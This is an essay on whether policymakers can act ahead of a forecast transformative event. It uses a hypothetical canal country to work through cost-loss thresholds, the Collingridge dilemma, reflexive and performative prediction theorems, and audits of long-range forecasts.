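# Can Policymakers Act in Advance of a Forecast Transformative Event?

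## What acting in advance means and what it requires

Advance action is a measure a government takes because of a forecast, before the forecast event happens. Governments routinely do this on a small scale, such as by salting roads before a frost or building schools for children who are still infants. It is less clear that they can do it for a transformative event, a change so large that existing institutions would stop working unless rebuilt.

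Imagine a small country that lives on a canal. Tolls pay for most public spending, and the country has no income tax because it has never needed one. A commission of engineers and shipping economists then reports that melting ice may open a shorter route elsewhere, and puts at 10% the chance that most of the traffic will leave within fifteen years. An income tax would replace the tolls, but voters would hate it, and the ministers who brought it in would probably leave office before anybody learned whether the country had needed it. The commission may also be wrong. And its report may alter the outcome: shipowners who read it might order ice-strengthened vessels and bring the new route forward, or the canal authority might cut its tolls and keep the traffic. (A forecast whose publication changes its own chance of coming true is a reflexive prediction.)

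The commission could have stated its forecast in other ways. "The traffic will leave in 2040" is a point forecast, which gives one outcome and no statement of doubt. "10% within fifteen years" is a probabilistic forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability under each policy, such as 15% if tolls stay where they are and 4% if the authority halves them. Ministers most need conditional forecasts because they have to choose between policies.

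### Five degrees of advance action

"Acting" covers very different levels of commitment. From the cheapest to the most committing, the canal government could do any of these:

1. Commission a study. It pays for a second opinion on the ice and the shipping market, at the price of some salaries.
2. Build capacity. It trains tax inspectors and sets up a register of incomes, without taxing anybody yet, so that a later decision can take effect faster.
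3. Pass a rule with a trigger, an observable condition, fixed beforehand, that sets off a prepared measure. Parliament enacts the income tax now, to start only if traffic falls by a fifth.
4. Reorganise agencies. The canal ministry hands its staff and budget to a new revenue service while the ships are still coming. The people who lose by this lose at once.
5. Try to prevent or delay the event, by slashing tolls or by seeking a treaty against polar shipping. If this works, nobody will ever know whether the forecast was right.

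Much of the recent argument about AI concerns government capacity. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, see a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years. They propose that governments prepare to regulate, rather than regulate now, by gathering information, protecting whistleblowers, learning to test models, and writing definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the cost to fall on taxpayers, with a negligible burden on companies. That looks optimistic, since their proposals include reporting requirements and mandatory testing, which companies would have to staff. *AI & Policy 1/3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar recommendation from British practice. One of its models is the Climate Change Act, which sets targets and leaves the means open. Its author has medium confidence in the conclusion and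 worries that an expert in institutional design would naturally see it as the answer.

### When acting pays

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding whether a warning justifies a precaution. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *L* the loss if it strikes an unprepared country, *e* the share of that loss which the measure averts, and *C* the cost of the measure. A government that does nothing faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. A government that acts pays *C* for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the measure cannot avert, *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Acting is the cheaper course when

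*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson derives the same threshold as the cost of acting divided by the loss that action can prevent. When protection is complete, *e* equals 1 and the threshold is *C*/*L*. Palmer and Richardson conclude in *Decisions, decisions…!* that if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

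Suppose the tax reform costs the canal country 1 billion, the departure of the ships would cost it 100 billion, and the reform would avert half of that loss. With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/50, so the reform is worthwhile if the probability of departure is above 2%. At the commission's 10%, the government would spend 1 billion to avoid an expected loss of 5 billion. Thresholds this low are common, and they mean that precautions can be worthwhile even when the loss is unlikely. Richardson collects estimates of the cost-loss ratio for bad weather in several trades, including 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

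Policymakers also need probabilities, because a point forecast often won't help them. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of rain and found that a single yes-or-no forecast had no value for users whose cost-loss ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. When the same centre issued probabilities, each user could choose the probability at which to act, and all of them gained more. A government with a threshold of 2% is well below the range in which the yes-or-no forecast was useful.

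*e* enters the formula in the same way as *p* and may be harder to know, though public argument about large forecasts tends to focus on *p*. If the income tax would replace only a twentieth of the lost revenue, the threshold rises from 2% to 20% and the commission's forecast no longer justifies the tax. Winter and Bullock argue that if a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution is a serious prospect, virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds of its going well is worth doing. Their arithmetic is right, because an enormous *L* makes up for a tiny *e*, but *e* has to be positive. A badly chosen measure could make the transition go worse, and a larger *L* would then increase the harm. *AI & Policy 1/3* advises delay when whether a policy would help or harm depends on a question that nobody has yet settled.

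The rule also assumes a decision-maker who faces the same choice many times and wants the lowest average cost. A road manager does, and can check whether roads freeze on one in ten of the nights with a 10% forecast, but the canal government chooses only once. Richardson's remedy is to replace money with utility, a number for how much the decision-maker minds each outcome. A government that dreads one ruinous loss should then act at a lower probability than the money alone would suggest. But using utility doesn't help the government check the 10% forecast, because there is no record of earlier lost canals to compare it with.

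### What the rule leaves out

The measure may itself do harm. If an income tax drives merchants abroad whether or not the ships leave, and this costs the country 2 billion, the total cost of acting is 3 billion and the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. Protective measures can also kill people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson's review of four decades of risk management, attributes roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people to the 2011 evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant. Projected radiation deaths among the public round to zero, though this is partly because of the evacuation.

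The timing of a policy also depends on what can be reversed. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* treats the case of pollution, where spending that the government cannot recover favours a later or weaker policy, while damage that nobody can undo favours an earlier or stronger one. If the ice holds, the canal country can dismiss its tax inspectors, but it would find it much harder to rebuild a dissolved canal ministry or recover from a default on the national debt.

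Waiting has value too, because the next forecast may be better. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss rule to cover this. In its example, an organiser can cancel a Saturday event cheaply on Thursday, or at a higher cost on Friday with a better forecast. The organiser should compare the cost of cancelling on Thursday with the expected cost of waiting. The expected cost of waiting is the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to force a cancellation, times the higher cancellation cost, plus the chance of going ahead and meeting bad weather, times the loss.

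Suppose that, in the canal example, a second study will report in three years, with a one-in-four chance of raising the probability to 40% and a three-in-four chance of ruling the danger out. The average is still 10%, as it must be if the first forecast was sound. A government that waits will need the reform only one time in four. If the reform still costs 1 billion by then, waiting has an expected cost of a quarter of a billion, against 1 billion for acting today. Waiting remains the better choice until the later price passes 4 billion. So even a forecast five times the threshold is not enough to show that the government should act now. In the model of Jewson and colleagues, acting early is never worthwhile unless it costs less than acting later.

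Their method requires an estimate of how much the next forecast will improve on this one. Weather services can make that estimate from past errors. In tests on real temperature forecasts, the method did better overall than simpler strategies, although the best of the simpler strategies beat it for some settings. Nobody has comparable figures for the next study of a transformative event.

### Lead time and build time

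The calculation above assumes that a government that waits can still prepare in time. Whether it can depends on lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the event, and build time, which is the time a government needs to get a new institution or capacity working. If the build time is longer than the lead time of the best later signal, a government that waits for that signal will not be ready in time.

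Suppose the canal country needs eight years to replace its tolls with a new tax: two to pass the law, three to hire inspectors and compile the register, and three to phase the tax in. The clearest later signal would be dredging at a deep-water port on the rival route, which engineers expect to begin five years before the traffic leaves. If the government waits for the dredging to begin, the tax won't be fully in place until three years after the toll revenue is gone, and the country will lose much of the protection that acting earlier would have given it.

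The government can avoid this without full reform by passing the law and compiling the register now, which leaves only the three-year phase-in. It can then wait for the dredgers and still finish with two years to spare. This is the best argument for building capacity early, and it requires only that the event be likely enough to justify the cheaper first steps. Winter and Bullock argue from the same premise, that governing capacity takes so long to build that waiting for the uncertainty to clear may leave too little time. The premise is plausible, but it depends on how much warning a signal would give as well as on how long capacity takes to build, and the warning time of a signal that nobody has yet seen has to be forecast too.

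### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave this difficulty its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know about the harm and still be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later governments could see both problems, but by then much else depended on the car as it was. In the cost-loss rule, *C* starts low while *p* and *e* are guesses, and has become very large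 by the time *p* and *e* are known.

Collingridge saw no hope in better prediction and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and favouring low fixed costs where the cost of repairing a mistake is unknown. He considered long lead times one sign of an inflexible technology, and would presumably have said the same of a tax reform that takes eight years.

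Croy replies that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy prefers to deny that the dilemma's two options are the only ones, because prediction is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car were far easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

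Parson's objection comes from the record, and I find no easy answer to it in Collingridge's scheme.

Parson argues that knowledge and control vary separately from case to case, and that one often makes up for the other. A new technology may do harm through materials and pollutants that regulators already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, but a small number of competent operators run them, so regulators could build in several layers of precaution. Control came late and slowly in cases involving a newly discovered mechanism of harm, such as smog from car exhausts or the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. He admits that late control counts as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay.

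His other hard cases are closer to transformative events. They are technologies whose risks depend mainly on how people and states respond to them, and loosely defined fields such as AI. In these cases, both knowledge and control are weak, and the dilemma still largely applies. Where waiting is unacceptable, Parson thinks governments should accept broader controls on weaker evidence, provided they can tighten or loosen those controls later. He concedes that this shifts power from elected bodies to technical ones.

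Writers who cite the dilemma often use only half of it. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI. Rost infers from the dilemma that governance should be built now, while systems and institutions are still flexible. But Collingridge argued just as firmly that early builders do not know what to build. The inference is safer for general capacity, such as expert staff and access to information, than for detailed rules.

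### Three conditions

Advance action therefore requires three things at once. First, the forecast must be good enough to use. The canal government needs to know only whether the chance is above or below the threshold, which is much less demanding than predicting the year. Second, officials must have reason to use the forecast, even though the costs come now and the benefits may go to their successors. Third, the measure must still work after shipowners, taxpayers and rival states have reacted to it and to the forecast. Formal theory and forecasting records help assess the first requirement, while election returns, surveys and the conduct of past governments help assess the second. Field trials, planning methods and historical cases, including arms races, help assess the third.

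## Theory: can a public forecast stay correct once people react to it?

The commission's 10% estimate may no longer be right once shipowners and the canal authority react to its report. Predictions of eclipses don't have this problem, because they don't affect the eclipse. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the problem defeated economic forecasting in general. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his 1928 argument. If a forecast has authority and a wide readership, people will buy, sell and invest differently because of it, which changes the quantity being predicted and makes the forecast wrong.

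Morgenstern's argument does not fit a 1932 bank run that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* recounts how depositors heard that their bank was about to fail and rushed to withdraw their money, which made it fail. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but provokes the behaviour that makes it true. People's reactions can therefore make a forecast correct as well as incorrect. Morgenstern would be right only if the reaction falsified every number a forecaster could publish.

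### The 1954 theorems

Two 1954 papers turned this into a mathematical question. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three asked whether a forecaster who allows for people's reaction can publish a number that is still correct after they react.

When the forecaster publishes *x*, the outcome that follows is *R*(*x*). The forecast is correct if *R*(*x*) = *x*. Such an *x* is called a fixed point, or here a self-consistent forecast. At least one exists if the outcome must lie within fixed limits, as a vote share lies between 0 and 100%, and *R* is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

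Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to prove that some forecast will be correct if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%, the two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The outcome that follows a forecast of 0 lies on the left edge, so it cannot be below the diagonal. The outcome that follows a forecast of 100% lies on the right edge, so it cannot be above the diagonal. Any unbroken line joining these two points inside the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast is correct wherever it does. In symbols, if *R*(*x*) is the outcome that follows a forecast of *x*, then *R*(0) − 0 is at least zero and *R*(1) − 1 is at most zero, so a continuous *R*(*x*) − *x* must equal zero for some *x* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends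 the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

The proof holds whether people follow the forecast or rebel against it, so it refutes the claim that a public forecast of human behaviour must always be wrong.

### An epidemic, a dam and a technology

Suppose an epidemic will kill 100,000 people if nobody changes their behaviour, and each thousand deaths in the published forecast frightens people into precautions that save 800 lives. In thousands, a forecast of *x* then leads to 100 − 0.8*x* deaths. If epidemiologists publish 100,000, which would be correct if nobody reacted, only 20,000 people die. If they publish 20,000, then 84,000 die. The self-consistent forecast, which stays correct after people react, solves *x* = 100 − 0.8*x*. This gives *x* = 100/1.8, or about 55,600 deaths.

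That is the only accurate forecast, but the false forecast of 100,000 would have saved another 35,600 people. A health minister might prefer the false one, but people would be unlikely to believe her next forecast.

Suppose engineers publish the chance that an old dam will fail this winter. The government will drain the reservoir if the published risk is 50% or more, and otherwise leave it full. The true risk is 10% if the reservoir is drained and 80% if it is full. Any published figure of 50% or more therefore leads to a true risk of 10%, and any lower figure leads to 80%, so no figure is correct. The theorem doesn't apply because the government's reaction changes abruptly at 50%, which makes the pencil line jump over the diagonal without touching it. Publishing the least inaccurate whole number isn't safe either. The engineers would choose 49%, which is 31 points from the true risk, over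 50%, which is 40 points from it, and the government would leave the reservoir full.

Jumps like this are common in policy. A government that follows the cost-loss rule does nothing below its threshold and acts above it. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel for the objection that the 1954 result rarely applies, because continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour. The objection seems right for one government with one threshold, but it is weaker for an epidemic, where millions of households each have their own threshold and their combined response changes almost smoothly.

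The last case is a technology that may arrive within ten years. If forecasters put the chance below 40%, investors stay away and the actual chance is 20%. If they put it at 40% or more, the technology attracts money and engineers, perhaps with rival states racing each other, and the actual chance is 70%. This reaction also jumps, but a self-consistent forecast can exist without continuity, even though continuity guarantees one. Here there are two, 20% and 70%. A forecaster who knows how investors will react cannot choose between them by asking which is correct, and her choice helps determine whether the technology arrives.

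### What the forecaster has to know

To find the 55.6, the epidemiologists had to know that the forecast would save 800 lives for every thousand deaths it predicted. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's market must know every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. A correct number may therefore exist that no forecaster can ever find. Grunberg himself later claimed only that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually" (*Predictability and Reflexivity*, 1986).

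Uncertainty makes it harder for a public forecast to stay correct. *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy of traders who are uncertain about the future. Even if that economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence, as forecasters normally want to, may therefore have no correct prediction to publish.

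The economist John Muth nevertheless drew on the 1954 papers for his theory of rational expectations (1961), in which people's forecasts agree with the model that describes their own behaviour. Modigliani and Simon both disliked the theory, however. *Expectations and reflexiveness* (2006) defends Morgenstern against both replies, arguing that each either fails or supplies a new reason for forecasts to go wrong. The mathematics of the 1954 papers is sound, so the dispute is over whether its conditions ever hold outside the model.

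Palacio-Vera tries to relax the hardest condition. In his model, many people each choose between two actions based on what they expect the others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers looking for the emptier of two roads. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people correct their expectations by some fraction of the error.

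If a good share of the group are hermits and people correct only part of each error, behaviour settles at a level that depends on their incentives and no longer on what anyone expected. A forecaster who predicts that level will eventually be right, even without knowing how many people believed the forecast. Suppose a traffic bureau announces that 60% of drivers will take the northern road, and 60% is the level at which behaviour settles. If drivers only half believe the forecast, the share taking that road may overshoot at first, but it will still settle at 60% after enough mornings.

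With trackers alone, whatever people expect is what happens, so there is no settling level. A public forecast is then correct only if everybody fully believes it. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that only half that share, seven-sixteenths, will do so. The public forecast is false, although the forecaster's private one is correct.

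Palacio-Vera admits that his conditions are demanding. There must be only one settling level, it must withstand random shocks, and people must reach it before it moves. His result also depends on people having repeated chances to correct themselves, as commuters do every morning. People facing a transformative event may get only one chance.

### What counts as a reflexive prediction

Philosophers took longer than economists to agree on how to define the problem. Suppose a bank has so many bad loans that it would fail on Friday even if nobody predicted it. On Monday an analyst announces that the bank will fail this week, depositors panic, and it closes on Wednesday. It is not obvious that the prediction fulfilled itself, because the bank would have failed that week anyway.

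Roger Buck opened the philosophers' debate in 1963 with a more complex definition than Merton's. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, observes that Buck and his successors all kept Merton's central idea that publication must change whether the prediction comes true. By that standard the analyst's prediction was not reflexive, because it would have come true even if it had not been published. George Romanos proposed in 1973 that a prediction is reflexive if the way it is stated or spread helps cause it to come true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, reads this to mean that publication must be sufficient for the result. The panic was sufficient to close the bank, so Romanos's definition makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Kopec objects that the prediction did not change the outcome.

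Kopec proposes two versions of his repair, one stronger than the other. A prediction is *strongly* reflexive if publishing it is sufficient to switch it from true to false or from false to true. This definition gives the sensible answer for the bank, but it excludes every case with an element of chance. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will toss coins. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. The announcement raises Jones's chance of winning from below 0.1% to above 99.9%, but the prediction isn't strongly reflexive, because all ten coins could still favor Smith.

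Kopec therefore calls a prediction *weakly* reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event. The analyst's announcement was not reflexive if the bank was already certain to fail. If the bank had a 90% chance of failing and the panic made failure certain, the announcement was reflexive by ten percentage points, even though the bank would very likely have failed without it. This definition is the best one for policy because officials seldom know for certain what would have happened without the forecast.

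Lowe argues from experiments on public goods that Kopec's definition still misses some of the effects predictions have on behaviour. One economic hypothesis predicts that people will contribute nothing to a common fund. Most groups gave 40 to 60% of their resources, but graduate students of economics gave only about 20%. Researchers still dispute whether economics training makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics. If the prediction itself had caused the students to give less, it would have changed their behaviour a lot and still been false, so it would barely count under Kopec's definition.

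The epidemic example shows the same gap more starkly. If a forecast of 60,000 deaths is published, 52,000 people die. If no forecast is published, 100,000 die. The forecast of exactly 60,000 is false in both cases, so it isn't reflexive on Kopec's definition, even though publishing it saves 48,000 lives. When a forecast gives an amount, it is more informative to ask how much publication changes the outcome than whether it changes the forecast's truth.

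The wording of a forecast also affects whether a reaction makes it more accurate. Patomäki reproduces Henshel's distinction between forecasts of a direction or rank and forecasts of an exact number. If a central bank predicts that inflation will rise, and workers respond by demanding higher wages, the forecast becomes more likely to be correct. If it predicts 4%, the same wage demands may push inflation to 6% and make the forecast less accurate. A self-defeating reaction, which works against the predicted change, makes both kinds of forecast less accurate.

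Reflexivity also makes a forecast's success less reliable evidence for the theory behind it. In another of Kopec's examples, three voters toss coins to choose between X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that voter A will choose X, and she predicts that X will win. If she says nothing, X is three times as likely to win when her hypothesis is true as when it is false. If her announcement persuades voter B to back X, the ratio falls to two, so a win for X is weaker evidence for her hypothesis. Kopec also describes a reaction that lowers the ratio to three-quarters, which makes a win for X evidence against her hypothesis, and another that raises it to four. A run of correct public forecasts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people reacted to them.

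### Forecasting again and again

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied the same loop under the name performative prediction. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives each model its own "distribution", the pattern of data that arises once people have reacted to that model, and distinguishes two kinds of success. A model is *stable* if, on the data it has produced, no other model would do better. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that model would produce.

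The stable forecast and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error can differ even for a coin. Adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of whatever chance the forecaster states. The stable forecast is 75%, because stating 75% makes the true chance 60 + 15 = 75%. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is about 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Exaggerating moves the forecast away from the true chance, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving a score by making the outcome more predictable "steering", as opposed to "learning".

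In the technology example, forecasts of 20% and 70% are both stable. A forecaster scored by squared error would prefer 20%, because an event with a 20% chance is easier to predict (expected error 0.16) than one with a 70% chance (0.21). The score therefore rewards the forecaster for discouraging the technology, regardless of whether it would benefit or harm the country.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close to each other if the forecaster's loss function curves strongly everywhere and changes only gradually with the data, and if the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber. The data a forecaster collects there match the forecast and generally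 don't show how a different forecast would have turned out.

The obvious way to look for a stable forecast is to publish a number, see what happens, publish the result as the next forecast, and repeat. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. The table follows the epidemic through seven waves, starting from a forecast of 50,000 deaths, with people reacting afresh in each wave. In the upper row, their reaction saves 800 lives for every 1,000 deaths forecast, and in the lower row it saves 1,200.

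| Lives saved per death forecast | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 58.4 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 54.1 |
| 1.2 | 50 | 40 | 52 | 37.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 | 59.0 |

At 0.8, the error shrinks by a fifth with each wave, and the forecasts converge on about 55,600 deaths. At 1.2, there is also a self-consistent forecast, at about 45,500 deaths, but the error grows by a fifth with each wave. From the fourteenth wave on, the forecasts alternate between zero and 100,000 deaths.

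A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues covers the general case. In it, ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the forecaster's loss curves around its minimum, and β how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change. Repeated re-forecasting converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, β equals γ, so the dividing line is a reaction of 1, which is why re-forecasting converges at 0.8 but not at 1.2. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee is lost if any of its assumptions fails, and that even when they all hold, the process reaches the stable point only in the limit.

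Smaller revisions help when the reaction is strong. If the epidemiologists move only halfway from the old forecast to the new result, the sequence in the lower row becomes 50, 45, 45.5, which is nearly settled after two steps. A forecaster can also go through the rounds mentally, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes, by trying a number, working out the reaction to it and revising before publishing anything. For an event that happens once, this is the only option, and it again requires knowing the reaction beforehand.

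The dam's engineers would never settle on a correct forecast by repeatedly revising it, because their forecasts would alternate between 80% and 10% forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an equivalent example that alternates between 1 and 0. A forecaster can avoid this cycle by choosing the number partly at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average however people react, even if their reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes and the forecaster does not know how they will react. The engineers could publish 50% about 44 times in a hundred and 49% the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average risk would then both be 49.4%.

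This is correct only in the limited sense that the forecasts agree with outcomes on tests too coarse to distinguish 49% from 50%. The true risk is 10% when the engineers publish 50%, and 80% when they publish 49%. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also learns over many rounds, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so it offers little to a government that faces the event once.

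### Why an honest forecaster may publish a biased number

So far the forecaster has either known the reaction or had time to learn it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) studies a forecaster who knows roughly how a policymaker will respond but not how strongly. This forecaster publishes biased numbers despite having no political motive and wanting only to minimize the average squared error.

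A simple version of their model shows why. Inflation will be 6% if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. The bank is equally likely to ignore its staff's forecast or to lower inflation by twice the gap between the forecast and the target. If the staff publish 4%, inflation turns out to be 6% or 2%. The average is 4%, so the forecast is unbiased, and the average squared error is 4. If they publish 3.6% instead, inflation turns out to be 6% or 2.8%. The average is now 4.4%, so the forecast is 0.8 points below what the staff expect, but the average squared error falls to 3.2.

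If the bank responds to the lower forecast, it responds less strongly, so the outcome is easier to predict. The staff accept a small error in a known direction to avoid a larger unpredictable one. In the model, this bias is always towards the policymaker's target. It disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how strong the response will be, but remains even if the policymaker works out what the forecaster is doing. By the same logic, a scientist unsure whether ministers will ignore a warning or overreact to it could minimise her error by understating the danger.

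Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare this with the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared between the 1970s and 2016. The forecasts were too high for some long periods and too low for others. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, a forecast one point higher was associated with inflation about one point higher. By the mid-2000s the relation had turned negative, and later vanished. Other economists have attributed these errors to irrational staff, or to a Federal Reserve more averse to errors in one direction than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu claim only that feedback could produce such a pattern, and they haven't fitted their model to the data. But they do establish the narrower conclusion that bias in a forecast that guides policy doesn't prove the forecaster was incompetent.

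### Conditional forecasts

A much simpler solution is for the dam's engineers to publish two risk estimates, 80% if the reservoir stays full and 10% if the government drains it. The estimate for whichever option the government chooses will be correct, because publishing the estimates affects the risk only by influencing that choice.

The cost-loss rule also requires the pair. Here *p* is 80% and *e* is 70 points out of 80, or seven-eighths, so the government should drain the reservoir if doing so costs less than 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, of the loss from a collapse. Neither *p* nor *e* can be worked out from a single number that already allows for the government's response.

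A conditional forecast can still be reflexive if readers react in ways that its conditions leave out. The canal commission could state the chance of losing the traffic at each level of tolls, but shipowners might still respond to the report by ordering ice-strengthened vessels. The conditions can also be unclear in official forecasts. Federal Reserve staff begin from an assumed path of interest rates, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu note that the staff choose this path partly based on the state of the economy and then adjust the results by judgement. If that judgement includes guesses about future policy, nobody can say exactly what the forecast is conditional on.

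The deeper difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. If the government drains the reservoir and the dam holds, the engineers will feel vindicated, but so will a sceptic who thought the risk was 10% all along and that draining wasted water. Both put the chance of failure after draining at 10%, so the outcome is not evidence for one view over the other. Even ten failures among a hundred drained reservoirs would not show which was right. The engineers' 80% estimate of the risk without draining goes untested for as long as governments act on it, and the minister who gave the order cannot show voters what she prevented.

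Dams that other governments left full would show what would have happened without draining only if they were similar to the drained ones, but governments presumably drain the reservoirs that look most dangerous. Choosing at random which places receive a measure would remove that problem. Governments can do this for floods and droughts, which recur and affect many places, but not for an event that would affect the whole country at once.

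## The track record of long-range forecasts

A minister deciding whether to believe the canal commission would want to know how accurate its earlier forecasts were. A weather forecaster has thousands of past forecasts to check, but researchers have produced only a few audits of forecasts made five to thirty years ahead. Most of these audits are small, and their results depend heavily on what the forecasters were trying to predict.

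### How to score a probability

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the ships will leave within fifteen years, neither outcome alone shows whether the forecast was right. Researchers therefore score a probability by how close it came to the outcome. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

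Suppose a rival commission had put the chance of losing the traffic at 30%. If the ships stay, the commission scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and its rival 0.09. If they leave, the commission scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and its rival 0.49. The commission with the worse estimate can therefore get the better score on a single event. But if both make a hundred such forecasts and ten of the events happen, the commission averages 0.09 and its rival 0.13, which is decent evidence that 10% was closer to the truth.

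A forecaster who said 0% all hundred times would average 0.10, almost as good as the commission, without ever giving a warning. The Brier score is therefore a weak test of warnings about rare disasters. The logarithmic score is stricter. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, without the minus sign. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 4.6, one who gave it 0.01% scores 9.2, and one who ruled it out scores infinity. Their Brier scores would all be between 0.98 and 1.

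### Why there are so few records

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how far a grantmaker should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In his review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises, mainly because of how people recorded their forecasts.

Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others are too vague to check. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer counts. Another was for "wide access" to a central data store between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users, millions or billions. Even a precisely worded forecast may be hard to check. When researchers tried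 to check a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, their two sources gave different figures, and one counted only people 15 and over.

Few of these forecasters said how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did well if she gave each of them a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each 90%. Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so an auditor can't tell whether a forecaster was skilled or chose easy questions. Muehlhauser commissioned a new audit from a team whose earlier methods he had found unusually transparent, but he advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it either.

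The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. In 2014 newspapers celebrated forecasts Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, know of no quantitative check of those forecasts. Writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list its successes and sceptics its worst failures, so both leave out the dull and half-right forecasts, which are probably the majority.

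### Nuclear weapons and borders

The best test of 25-year probability forecasts was a minor part of a larger project. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters to estimate the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

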